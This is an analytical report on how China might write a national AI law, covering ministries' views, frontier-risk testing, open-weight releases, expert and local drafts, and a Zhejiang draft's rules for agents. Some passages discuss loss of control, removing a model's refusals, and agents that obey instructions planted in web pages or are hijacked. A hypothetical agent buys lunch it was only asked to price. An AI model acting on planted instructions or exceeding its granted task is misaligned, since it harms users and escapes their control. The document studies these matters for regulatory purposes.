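"Coordinating development and security" belongs to Xi's national security doctrine, which dates from 2014 and extends the idea of security to the economy, technology and many other areas. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee made it one of the principles for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, as Minister of State Security Chen Yixin notes in a Party journal (*Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, 2026). China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the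 15th 5-year plan* attributes the principle's promotion to the leadership's view that threats to China are the worst since the reform era began.

The phrase does not specify which aim takes priority when the two conflict. In his government work report to the NPC in March 2026, Premier Li Qiang said that security is the precondition for development and that development guarantees security. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 gives development and security equal weight.

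The Data Security Law of 2021 shows what the phrase has meant in practice. It commits the state to coordinating development and security, and one chapter promises support for data infrastructure, standards and training. A company cannot sue the state for that support, but it can be fined for neglecting the security duties in later chapters. The Cybersecurity Law, which has included the phrase and the clause on AI since January 2026, has a similar imbalance. The law scholar Zou Xuegeng argues in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, that the clause treats AI as more than a danger to contain, but still as subject to regulation. That is a fair reading, though it would fit almost any rule that regulators later based on the clause.

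The innovation aim has sometimes changed what companies must do. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI that would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain, within three months, any model that produced forbidden content. In the final version, published that July, the agency asked only for effective steps to improve the data, removed the retraining deadline, and added a line about giving development and security equal weight. If an AI bill appears, companies will probably be affected more by the duties its drafters leave out than by its clauses promising support.

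### What the state wants a law to supply

Li's report came a week before He Rong's statement, and its passage on AI is almost entirely about growth. Li promised very large computing clusters, better datasets, support for open-source communities and faster adoption of AI agents. He gave AI governance one clause of eight Chinese characters and did not mention an AI law.

The main programme in the report is "AI Plus", which the State Council launched in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese policy documents, describes it as a strategy for spreading AI throughout society, with no single fund or project behind it. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its AI Plus document also calls for legislation on AI's healthy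 development, so officials see the law partly as a way to meet these targets.

Legislation could help most with data. The State Council wants property and copyright rules suited to AI, and it wants publicly funded projects to open their copyrighted material. Both involve deciding who may use what and on which terms, which legislatures routinely do. Legislation could do less for computing power, because computing clusters depend on money, electricity and advanced chips, and a Chinese statute cannot lift American restrictions on chip sales.

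Companies also want to know which rules will apply to a product by the time it is ready. At the 3 November press conference, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, the planning agency, promised transition periods, compliance guidance and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries, according to the news site Phoenix. Wang also said departments would regularly review their rules and revise outdated ones. These promises are more specific than anything He Rong offered in March, and ministries could keep most of them without a new law.

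There is also an economic argument for regulating safety. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in January 2026 that a country's success in AI competition would depend on how widely it used the technology. Global Times reported his view that power companies and banks will hold back from using AI until they know how much damage an error could do and who would be liable. Clear liability rules could therefore increase demand from such customers.

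### How concrete each risk is

Regulators have defined prohibited content more precisely than any other risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* notes that the 2023 rules forbid, among other things, output that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. Developers must test for such output before launch and meet fixed pass rates. Because this definition of risk includes political speech that many other countries protect, a law could reduce the risk and still make a chatbot less useful and less honest.

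**Fraud and harm to users** are also fairly concrete risks. Zou mentions criminals who imitate faces and voices, a practice the Supreme People's Court addressed in its September guidance. The market regulator has worked with several other countries on a guideline covering deepfakes and model "poisoning", the deliberate corruption of training data. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) calls it the first proposed international standard on governing generative AI. It is still a proposal, and such standards are normally voluntary.

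The pledges on job losses are much vaguer. Li promised better measures to promote employment as AI develops, and Wang said the government would monitor the effects and provide social protection. Neither announced a duty for employers. Workers have to rely on ordinary labour law, which can help. In a case that Beijing officials published in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a man after automating his work.

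National security requirements are more concrete for data than for models, because companies already need official clearance to send important data abroad. The commerce ministry's October 2026 proposal to control exports of 23 AI technologies is a sign of growing concern, although AsiaOne reported that it would exempt technology already released as open source.

China's top leader supports keeping AI under human control, but almost no binding rules specify how to do so. On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, Xinhua reported. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, includes a Chinese statement that people must be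 able to "press the stop button at critical moments". No Chinese rule yet defines these moments or requires developers to show that their stop mechanisms work.

### Chen Yixin's call for a risk control system

State Security Minister Chen Yixin set out a security agenda for AI in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine on 13 September 2026. According to the opening of the piece, which Caixin published, he wanted China to speed up building a system to prevent and control AI security risks, and to use "high-level security" to promote healthy and orderly development.

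Chen lists six risks: political manipulation, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign control of key technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. He does not include job losses or loss of human control. He is most specific about cyberattacks, citing two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as evidence that attackers can now find and combine software flaws automatically.

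China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister proposed closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and faster progress on specific laws for AI research, development, use and oversight. Laws that cover research would go well beyond the current generative AI rules.

| | Justice ministry | Economic planners | State security |
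|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers in 2026 | He Rong and Wu Zeng | Wang Ruomeng | Chen Yixin |
| Risks emphasised | "Potential risks", without detail | Security incidents, software flaws, effects on jobs | Political manipulation, cyberattacks, espionage |
| Main request | Faster research on comprehensive legislation | Basic legislation, safety standards, sandboxes | Monitoring, security reviews, specific laws |

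The ministries overlap more than the table suggests. Wang also wants companies to disclose incidents and vulnerabilities, and countries to warn each other about them. The NDRC official told reporters that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international security incident, according to Sina Finance. Chen wants more research on chips and basic software because he counts dependence on foreign technology as a security risk.

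They differ more over particular products. Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026) reported that in March the computer scientist Gao Wen, an NPC deputy, cited the craze for an open-source agent nicknamed the "lobster" as a sign of China's growing capacity for innovation. Six months later Chen said outsiders could use the same kind of tool to take over computers and steal data. Both descriptions are plausible, because an agent is useful when its owner lets it control the computer, and an attacker who hijacks it gets the same control.

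Chen's article suggests that the security ministry will want a say in any bill, but it does not show that the government has moved closer to a strict law. Liu reports in *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure, state security chief warns* that Chen had warned about AI and cyberattacks in the same magazine before. His phrase "specific laws" could also mean narrower measures like those China already passes.

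### Would a law cover the most severe risks?

The most capable, or "frontier", models pose mainly two kinds of severe risk. A person might use a model to build a biological weapon or disable a power grid, or a model might evade human control. Chinese scientists took up these dangers before the government did, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that their concerns were gaining some influence among policymakers. A Party decision of July 2024 called for a system to supervise AI safety. In February 2025 China launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats this as part of a more concrete discussion of catastrophe.

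The 15th Five-Year Plan gives only general support for regulating AI risks. The Party's proposals for the plan call for better AI laws and list AI, biology and nuclear technology among the new fields in which China must strengthen national security. Phoenix reports that the plan also provides for sandboxes and "trigger-based" supervision, in which regulators step in when a certain condition is met. A dangerous capability could be such a condition, but Phoenix presents the idea as a way to tolerate mistakes by innovators. The security paragraph in Li's summary of the plan for the NPC covers food, energy, property and debt, and does not mention AI.

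The AI Safety Governance Framework is far more explicit about risks. According to Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, the government drafted the second version with research institutions and companies and released it on 15 September 2025. It covers AI assistance with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, the misuse of open-source models, and loss of control. But it is guidance, so companies are not required to follow it.

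In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) examine how much of this is binding and conclude that current regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems. They also infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, because the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. This inference may be too strong, since an entry in a long list of hazards shows that officials want someone to watch for AI incidents, but not how bad an incident they have in mind.

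Their proposal builds on China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Each frontier developer would adopt a safety policy in roughly these steps:

1. Name the dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as helping a novice make a pathogen.
2. Set a threshold for each one in advance.
3. Commit to particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold.
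4. Test at set intervals, including during development.

California has required large developers to publish and follow frameworks of this kind since January 2026. China has a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Seventeen Chinese companies also promised in December 2024 to test their models before release, but it is hard to know what they do in practice. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests below one in five.

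A Chinese AI law will probably mention severe risks, since Xi has asked for legislation, monitoring and emergency plans together. A binding duty to test for them is less likely in a first version. Cyberattack is the best candidate for such a duty, because both Chen and scientists treat it as a present threat. At a meeting in London in April 2026, Chinese and foreign researchers warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level attack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Loss of control has less support as a reason for strict rules. In September the business daily Yicai compared the fear of it to early anxiety about steam engines and argued against slowing down.

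### Safety tests for an openly downloadable model

Officials usually present innovation and safety as compatible. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin, called them "two wings of one body" in Economic Daily. His company sells security products, so the claim suits his business. The two aims are harder to reconcile when a Chinese developer wants to publish the weights of a powerful new model, the numbers that determine how it works, for anyone to download and run. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to require a safety test first.

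China's existing rules don't clearly require a security assessment before a developer uploads a model for others to download. The assessment covers only public services, and uploading a file may not count as providing one. A developer that also runs a chatbot must have the chatbot assessed, but mostly for what it says. A model that declines political questions can still be very good at writing code for cyberattacks.

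The case for a test is that publishing a model is irreversible. The regulator can order a company to suspend a dangerous hosted chatbot, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals. Testing is also feasible. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often untrained people could obtain complete attack code.

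The case against testing open models starts from how much China gains from them. Phoenix cites research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the AI platform Hugging Face in which Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), by an American security think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and treats the spread of those systems as a threat to the United States. Beijing has good reason to see that spread as a success. A developer could lose its lead while waiting for a slow test, and testing every modified version would be unworkable.

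Wu's argument about trust is weaker here than it seems. A developer can win a bank's business with a voluntary certificate showing that its model is reliable. But a test for dangerous capabilities mostly protects people who never chose to use the model, such as patients at a hospital that someone uses it to attack. The developer gains little from protecting them, which is the usual reason for making a safety test compulsory.

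A narrow rule could still serve both aims most of the time. It would cover only the most capable models, give the testers a fixed deadline, and exempt modified versions that add no serious new ability. The testers would have to test each model with its safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads it can remove them. Most models would probably pass after a short delay.

The aims conflict when a model fails a safety test and its developer cannot remove the dangerous ability without ruining the model. The developer could offer it only as a hosted service, where it can watch for misuse and cut off users, but it would lose the downloads and the models that others build on them. If a foreign company then released a similar model for download, China would have given up those benefits and still faced much of the danger. The international coordination Wang called for would reduce this problem only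 if other governments also restricted such releases.

Thresholds agreed in advance would help, because developers accept limits more easily before they have a valuable model to lose. Someone would still have to set the thresholds and enforce them against a leading national company. The economic planners would have strong reasons to favour release. State security officials might be divided, since Chen worries about both cyberattacks and technological dependence. A regulator could cite "coordinating development and security" to justify either allowing or blocking a release, so a law that only repeated the phrase would leave the choice to whichever agency had more influence at the time.

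## What a national AI law might contain

Neither the State Council nor the legislature has published a draft AI law, so predictions about its contents have to rely on other texts. Legal scholars have written several complete drafts. Two cities passed AI regulations in 2022, and two provinces and six more cities were preparing their own in 2026. None of these texts binds the NPC or its Standing Committee.

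Expert drafts can precede legislation by many years. In the mid-2000s Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led an expert draft of a personal information law, but the legislature did not pass such a law until 2021. Scholars can write about liability, copyright or the police without asking any ministry. Local officials have less freedom and must get their texts passed, so their drafts are probably better evidence of what Chinese officials can agree on.

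### Three expert drafts

| Draft | Versions | Main way of controlling risk | Help for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | 1.0 in August 2023, 2.0 in 2024 | Permits for AI on an official list | Lighter liability for free open-source AI, in version 2.0 |
| Scholars' draft, associated with Zhang Linghan | March 2024 | Extra duties for "critical AI" | Training on copyrighted works allowed in most cases |
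| Zhejiang University draft | 1.0 in October 2026, 2.0 on 7 November 2026 | Limits on what AI agents may do for a user | Fewer duplicate checks and procedures before launch |

Nanjing University has a draft basic law too, though little about its contents seems to be public.

The Model AI Law has the strictest controls of the three. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of the first version. A new National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services, chosen for their importance and the harm they could do. Anyone developing or offering something on the list would need a permit, while other developers and providers would only have to file. China already uses negative lists to control foreign investment, so officials would know how to run one. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose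 models on which others build, would also have to publish social responsibility reports.

The 2024 scholars' draft defines a category of critical AI instead of relying on a list of products. The category includes systems in critical infrastructure, systems that seriously affect people's basic rights, and foundation models above a certain scale. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists supervision of this category as a main feature of the draft and records that the draft has penalties for non-compliance (*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, 2024). These penalties are weak evidence of what a national law would impose, because ministries would bargain over the amounts.

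The scholars' draft is generous to developers on training data. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the draft as permitting training on copyrighted material in most cases and protecting work that people create with AI's help. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes a later academic proposal that would clarify when developers of open-source foundation models may train on protected works. It would also strengthen the "safe harbour", which shields a service from liability for infringements by users or models if the service meets certain conditions.

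Four institutes in Zhejiang, including the university's law school, issued the first version of the Zhejiang draft. According to Caixin, it covers whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a language model gets something wrong, and how victims of deepfake videos can collect evidence. Scholars told the magazine that it also responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance checks, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. A permit system like the one in the Model AI Law would be hard to reconcile with easing those burdens, unless the list of what needs a permit were very short.

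Zhang has become less attached to a single statute, at least in public. In April, Zhang (2026) wrote in *Progressive AI regulation* that China's approach stands out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems and not for one overarching law. She was describing what China has done so far, and she may still want the law she helped to draft. But her description suggests that even the people who write draft laws don't assume that one will soon be enacted.

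### Open-source models and liability

A range of people favor leniency toward open-source developers. Under version 2.0 of the Model AI Law, someone who publishes free, open-source code for building AI would not be liable for harm if they had clearly explained its function and risks. Someone who publishes a whole system free and open-source could have their liability reduced if they showed that they had proper compliance measures. The Supreme People's Court took a similar position in its September guidance to judges. Shen Weixing, the Tsinghua law professor, explained to CCTV that open-source developers give their work away and cannot control what others later do with it.

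Shen's argument is convincing for a small code library but much less so for a very capable model, because the developer's loss of control is what makes releasing such a model dangerous. A national law could easily include the exemption and leave this problem for later, particularly since the scholars and judges who support the exemption are mostly thinking about copyright and ordinary damage claims.

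Scholars disagree more about commercial services. Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Procuratorate Daily that the old defence of "technological neutrality" assumed a company had no real control over how people used its technology. Developers of generative AI choose the training data, design the model and filter its output, so in Pan's view they take part in producing the content and cannot simply rely on the safe harbour that protected websites. The 2025 proposal described by MLex takes the opposite approach. The court's notice rule for chatbots is closer to that proposal, and a legislature that wants to help the industry would probably start there.

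The lawyer Zeng Lin suggested to the same newspaper that responsibility should depend on who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could foresee the harm. One company will often meet all three criteria, but not always. For example, the maker of a free AI agent may earn nothing from it, while a delivery platform earns a commission from restaurants on every order the agent places.

### The Zhejiang draft's rules for agents

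Most of the new material in the second version of the Zhejiang draft concerns AI agents. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) describes these rules in detail and includes explanations by Li Wenlong, the law school researcher who drafted them.

The draft separates three kinds of permission that are easy to run together:

- **Permission to do a task.** The user decides what the agent may do, for how long, with what limits, and whether it may hand work to another agent.
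- **Authority to make contracts.** This is a matter of civil law. Letting an agent log in to an account and read the bills does not allow it to pay anyone from that account.
- **Access to someone else's system.** The user's consent does not automatically oblige a shopping or delivery platform to let the agent in.

One instruction can give more than one of these permissions. For example, telling an agent to pay a particular electricity bill may both assign it a task and authorize it to pay the electricity company.

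The agent may have only the permissions it needs for the task. It may not extend them by reinterpreting the task or calling on other software, and any extension needs fresh consent from the user. Actions that could have serious or hard-to-reverse consequences, such as making transfers, posting publicly, deleting important data or controlling a device, require either confirmation by a person or limits the user has set in advance. If a commission or business relationship could materially influence the agent's choices, the company must tell the user.

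An agent reads web pages and messages written by strangers, and it can mistake text on a malicious page for an order from its user. The draft therefore requires companies to stop agents from carrying out instructions in outside content. It also requires them to check the identity of the tools an agent uses and keep login details separate.

In July a team at East China University of Political Science and Law published a white paper with ten legal principles for agents, drawing on practice in Singapore, the United States and Australia. According to CCTV, these principles too include minimum permissions and final human responsibility, so that companies cannot avoid responsibility by citing an agent's autonomy.

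### An agent orders lunch without being asked

If a user asks an AI agent to compare lunch prices at two restaurants, the agent might order a 60-yuan meal from the cheaper one and pay from the user's account. Under the Zhejiang draft, which Li explains with almost the same example, this case raises four separate questions.

1. *Did the agent go beyond its task?* Yes. Comparing prices does not include buying, and the agent may not decide for itself that the user must be hungry. If the user had told it to choose a set meal within a budget, picking the dearer of two meals would not in itself have been a breach.
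2. *Should someone have confirmed the payment?* Perhaps not. The rule covers transfers with serious or hardly reversible consequences, and 60 yuan for lunch is arguably neither. For a transfer of 60,000 yuan it would clearly apply.
3. *Does the order bind the user?* It might. The order is not automatically the user's responsibility just because it came from their account, and it is not automatically void because the AI made a mistake. The answer depends on what the user authorised, what the restaurant could see, and whether the restaurant reasonably relied on it.
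4. *Who pays for the mistake?* Each company answers for the part it controls, according to its fault, its degree of control and how far it caused the loss. If the agent's software took an "order now" button as an instruction, its provider is the obvious candidate. If the payment service had charged twice for one order, the user would have a claim against that service.

The draft helps users most after something has gone wrong. If the user notices before payment and gives an instruction to stop, any service that receives it must obey it and pass it on to the others involved. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel a valid order that already exists, and refunds are a separate matter. The company that deals directly with the user must accept the complaint, even if it blames someone else's model. The user can also ask for records of what they authorised and what the agent did, and should normally get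 an answer within 15 working days.

Without the draft, a court would begin with the Civil Code's rules on agency, which concern people who act for others. An agent's act binds the person represented if it was within the agent's authority, if that person later approves it, or if the other side had good reason to believe that the agent had authority. The restaurant has a strong argument on the last ground, because it received a paid order from a real account and had no way of knowing that the user only wanted a comparison.

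The E-Commerce Law probably helps the restaurant as well, because it says that a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system. The legislature passed it in 2018, when such systems mostly followed fixed rules, so a judge might hesitate to apply it to software that makes its own plans. Still, the user would probably have to pay for the lunch. Chinese consumers can usually return goods bought online within seven days, but not perishable ones.

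The agency rules fit less well if the restaurant loses. Under the Civil Code, it could then demand performance or compensation from the unauthorised agent, but software has no money or legal personality. The Zhejiang draft states that an AI agent is neither a civil subject nor an agent in the legal sense. That would prevent a company from arguing that its software is the responsible party, although Chinese courts seem unlikely to accept that argument anyway.

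The user could then claim the 60 yuan from the agent's provider, under their contract or by proving fault. So the same company would probably bear the cost under both the present law and the draft. The draft would make the mistake less likely and the claim easier to prove, because the user would have the records and could point to a clear rule that the provider had broken. Almost nobody sues over a 60-yuan lunch, so the duty to handle complaints may matter more than the rules on liability.

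### Whether a platform must let the agent in

To compare the restaurants, the agent needs their prices, which it usually has to get from a delivery platform. The platform may have its own agent and not much want to help a competitor's.

The Zhejiang draft takes a middle position. A platform that already lets its own agent or other companies' agents order through an interface must publish the conditions for access and may not treat a qualified applicant worse merely for being a competitor. It can set reasonable conditions for security, capacity or cost, but it must explain any refusal and let the applicant challenge it. The rule doesn't apply if there is no such interface and the agent reads the screen and imitates a user's clicks. The platform doesn't have to allow this, but the lack of an interface doesn't make it illegal.

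This could give a platform a reason not to open an interface at all, because opening one to a single partner creates a duty to treat that partner's rivals equally. The rule still covers the most worrying case, in which a large platform lets its own agent place orders but shuts out all others.

An opinion article in Yicai argues for going further. It criticises "double authorisation", a rule from some Chinese unfair competition cases that requires an outside company to get consent from both the user and the platform before taking the user's data. If that became the general rule, the article says, a user could lawfully press a button to search for flights, but an agent pressing it on the user's instructions would break the law. The article proposes making the user's clear and specific permission the basis for access within their own account.

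Two foreign decisions lend some support to the Yicai article's argument. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be accessing Amazon. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore other companies' AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. Neither decision was a final ruling that agents may access whatever their users can. The Yicai article also acknowledges that agents could collect too much data or overload a platform's fraud controls, the concerns behind the platforms' demand for a say.

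China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law already partly addresses this question. Since 2025 it has forbidden businesses to obtain other businesses' data by fraud, coercion or bypassing technical protections. A judge applying this clause would ask how the agent got the prices. The agent's operator would have a good defence if the agent only read a page the user could see, but not if it got around a block.

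Li and colleagues from more than ten universities, law firms and research institutes have also issued a voluntary initiative with ten rules for agents that work across platforms. Li explains the platforms' reluctance to open up with two models from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, all platforms would gain if they all opened up, but each does better by staying closed whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, each platform would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the others, but settles for a smaller, safer gain because it can't. Hangzhou Net reports that the initiative would leave the degree of openness to negotiation and not force anyone to open an interface. A voluntary code can help in a stag hunt by building trust, but it does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a platform that gains from staying closed can decline to join. If Li is right that some platforms are in that position,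 opening them up will require a binding rule like the one in the draft law.

### How far the local regulations have got

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI regulations in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A second, larger wave consists of eight new texts, none of which had been adopted as of mid-October, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Outlook, a weekly magazine of the Xinhua news agency.

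| Place | Stage in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Revised draft about to go to a third reading |
| Jiangsu province | First reading in July |
| Nanjing | First reading in late June |
| Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen | At first reading, with second readings to follow |
| Guangdong province | Draft published for comment, not yet before the legislature |
| Hangzhou | Draft published for comment, not yet before the legislature |

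Jiangsu will not have its regulation before 2027. Its standing committee planned a second reading in November and a vote by the full provincial congress early in the new year, Yangtze Evening Post reported. Guangzhou's regulation would not take effect immediately after a final vote, because ordinary cities need their province's approval for their regulations. Xiamen, a special economic zone like Shenzhen, can avoid that step if it uses its special powers, as the title of its draft implies it will.

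These are mainly laws to attract business. Nanjing's draft has 62 articles in seven chapters, only one of which is about safety, according to Yangtze Evening Post. The city has more than 3,600 AI companies and hopes to attract more. Five of the drafts support "one-person companies", whose founders use AI in place of staff. Nanjing would offer these companies communities with legal, financial and marketing services, Nanjing Daily reports. Guangdong and Hangzhou have provisions on the "token economy", named after the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for their services. Such provisions may be outdated within a few years.

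A promise in a local regulation can also be hard to turn into results. Shenzhen's regulation required the government to publish lists of places where AI could be used. The city legislature later found that officials had to some extent put more effort into publishing the lists than into getting the technology used. A national law with similar clauses would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

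### Provisions the local drafts share

**Graded supervision** is the most common proposal. Under the 2022 regulations, regulators assess high-risk uses beforehand and issue warnings about them, while companies disclose information about medium- and low-risk uses in advance and regulators control those uses afterwards. The new drafts keep this structure and make it clearer that the grade should depend mainly on how people use a system. The same model could then be low-risk as a writing aid and high-risk in a hospital. Dong Yulan, the official responsible for AI at Hangzhou's planning agency, told Outlook that the grades should change as the technology does. Officials would still have to write the list of high-risk uses later, which is the difficult part.

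The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts include **supervised trials**, or regulatory sandboxes, for new products whose risks are uncertain. A city can relax only its own rules, so it could let a delivery robot use certain streets but couldn't excuse a chatbot from the Cyberspace Administration's security assessment. Trials would be much more useful under a national law that allowed regulators to suspend national requirements.

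Jiangsu and Hangzhou differ on the **explanation of algorithmic decisions**. In Jiangsu, if an algorithm's decision could affect someone's rights or the public interest in fields such as health care, finance, public administration or justice, the AI provider would have to give an understandable explanation on request. Under the Hangzhou draft, the provider would assess whether the algorithm is fair and explainable, and tell its users how it works and where its limits are. If a bank used an algorithm to refuse a loan, the Jiangsu rule would help the applicant, while the "user" under the Hangzhou draft might well be the bank. The Personal Information Protection Law already entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, so Jiangsu would be extending an existing right.

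Hangzhou would also regulate the government's use of AI. Officials who use an algorithm to help make public decisions would have to disclose its basic logic and main parameters and keep a record of the whole process. This is one of the few provisions in the local drafts that would restrain the state, and it deserves more attention than the clauses on tokens.

**Job protection** appears in the Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts, which would both have labour officials monitor AI's effect on employment. Hangzhou's also refers to employers who use AI as an excuse for malicious layoffs or to avoid their obligations to workers, and a Hangzhou business newspaper reports that it provides for early warnings by industry and occupation. Most of these duties fall on officials. National labour law would still govern an employer that actually replaces workers with software.

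Some of the newest disputes fall outside these clauses. In April 2026 there was a public outcry over a company reported to have turned a departed employee into a digital human that carried on working, a problem that monitoring job numbers would not address. Wu Xuan, a law scholar at Shanghai Normal University, told Procuratorate Daily that a worker's voice, face and recognisable way of speaking are personal information, so the company needs consent.

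The drafts also repeat many national rules, including those on security assessment, ethics review, filing and labelling. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, sees the similarities as a sign of consensus that could inform a national law. This is partly right, but the eight drafts were not developed independently. Four come from Jiangsu, where the province and three of its cities are legislating at once, and two come from Guangdong. All of the places are on the prosperous coast, and their drafters could copy from the same national documents and the same two earlier regulations. A poor inland province might have proposed something quite different.

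### What a city or province cannot settle

The user who got an unwanted lunch may live in Nanjing, use an agent from a company in Hangzhou and order through a platform in Beijing. None of these cities can decide who pays, because the Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law, along with crimes and court procedure, for national statutes. The experts and officials interviewed by Outlook therefore left liability, citizens' rights, supervision across regions and international rules to the national level. They wanted a national law to establish that AI has no legal personality and to divide responsibility among a service's providers, deployers and users.

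Copyright is another national matter, although Hangzhou's draft addresses it. The draft calls for flexible supervision that would moderately extend the fair use of protected works in training while protecting the owners' lawful rights. A city cannot add an exception to the Copyright Law. At most, Hangzhou could tell its officials to be lenient, and an author could still sue the developer. Zeng describes a similar limit on the national rules on generative AI. Judges can use them to decide how careful a company should have been, but as departmental rules they don't provide a direct legal basis for deciding who owns a work or whether a company has infringed it.

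Hangzhou's proposed exemption for open-source data has the same weakness. The city can promise not to penalize someone who shares a dataset, but it cannot take away the claims of people whose data is in it.

Local experiments have shaped national policy before. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe how pilot projects in automated driving and in financial AI developed into national standards. Local experimentation works best for questions that a trial can answer, such as whether a vehicle is safe on certain roads. The legislature would not learn much from a trial in Hangzhou about whether illustrators should be paid when their work is used as training data, because that is mostly a question about how to divide money.

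### What a national law would probably include

| Provision | Where it appears | Prospects in a national law |
|---|---|---|
| Support for data, computing power and adoption | All the local texts | Almost certain |
| Graded supervision | Expert drafts and local texts | Very likely, with the list of high-risk uses left to regulators |
| Human responsibility for what AI does | Zhejiang draft, July white paper, Outlook's interviews | Very likely |
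| Supervised trials | Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts | Likely |
| Lighter treatment of open source | Model AI Law 2.0, Hangzhou draft, court guidance | Likely, perhaps with exceptions |
| Explanation of important decisions | Jiangsu and Hangzhou drafts | Fairly likely |
| Monitoring of job losses | Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts | Fairly likely, as a task for officials |
| Copyright exception for training | 2024 scholars' draft | Uncertain |
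| Permits for listed kinds of AI | Model AI Law | Less likely |
| Detailed rules for agents | Zhejiang draft 2.0 | Less likely in the law itself |

These estimates are based only partly on how often a provision recurs. The provisions near the top also demand little of anyone. Every ministry can accept graded supervision as long as it expects to write the grades for its own field, and industry has no reason to object to subsidies. Even Zhi Zhenfeng, a scholar who would wait for a unified law, agrees with much of this list. He told Legal Daily that legislation should give a prominent place to encouraging innovation and provide for sandboxes and tolerance of mistakes.

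The copyright exception also recurs fairly often, but it would hurt authors and publishers. Some Chinese books now print a warning against using them to train AI, Procuratorate Daily reports. The Supreme People's Court couldn't settle the question in September, and the legislature might prefer to leave it for a revision of the Copyright Law.

This forecast could most easily be wrong about permits. Recent proposals mostly aim to reduce the procedures before launch, and only the Model AI Law, first drafted in 2023, relies on a list of activities that need permission. But ministries cannot create a permit through departmental rules, so security officials who wanted one after a serious cyberattack might ask for it in a national law. A narrow permit for the most dangerous systems seems more plausible than the Model AI Law's general list.

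Agents are changing too fast for a statute to regulate them in much detail. A national law could contain a few of Li's principles, such as minimum permissions and human confirmation for serious actions, and leave the rest to the Cyberspace Administration and other departments. His distinction between permission to do a task and authority to make a contract would be worth putting in the law itself, because it concerns civil rights and should still make sense when today's agents are obsolete.
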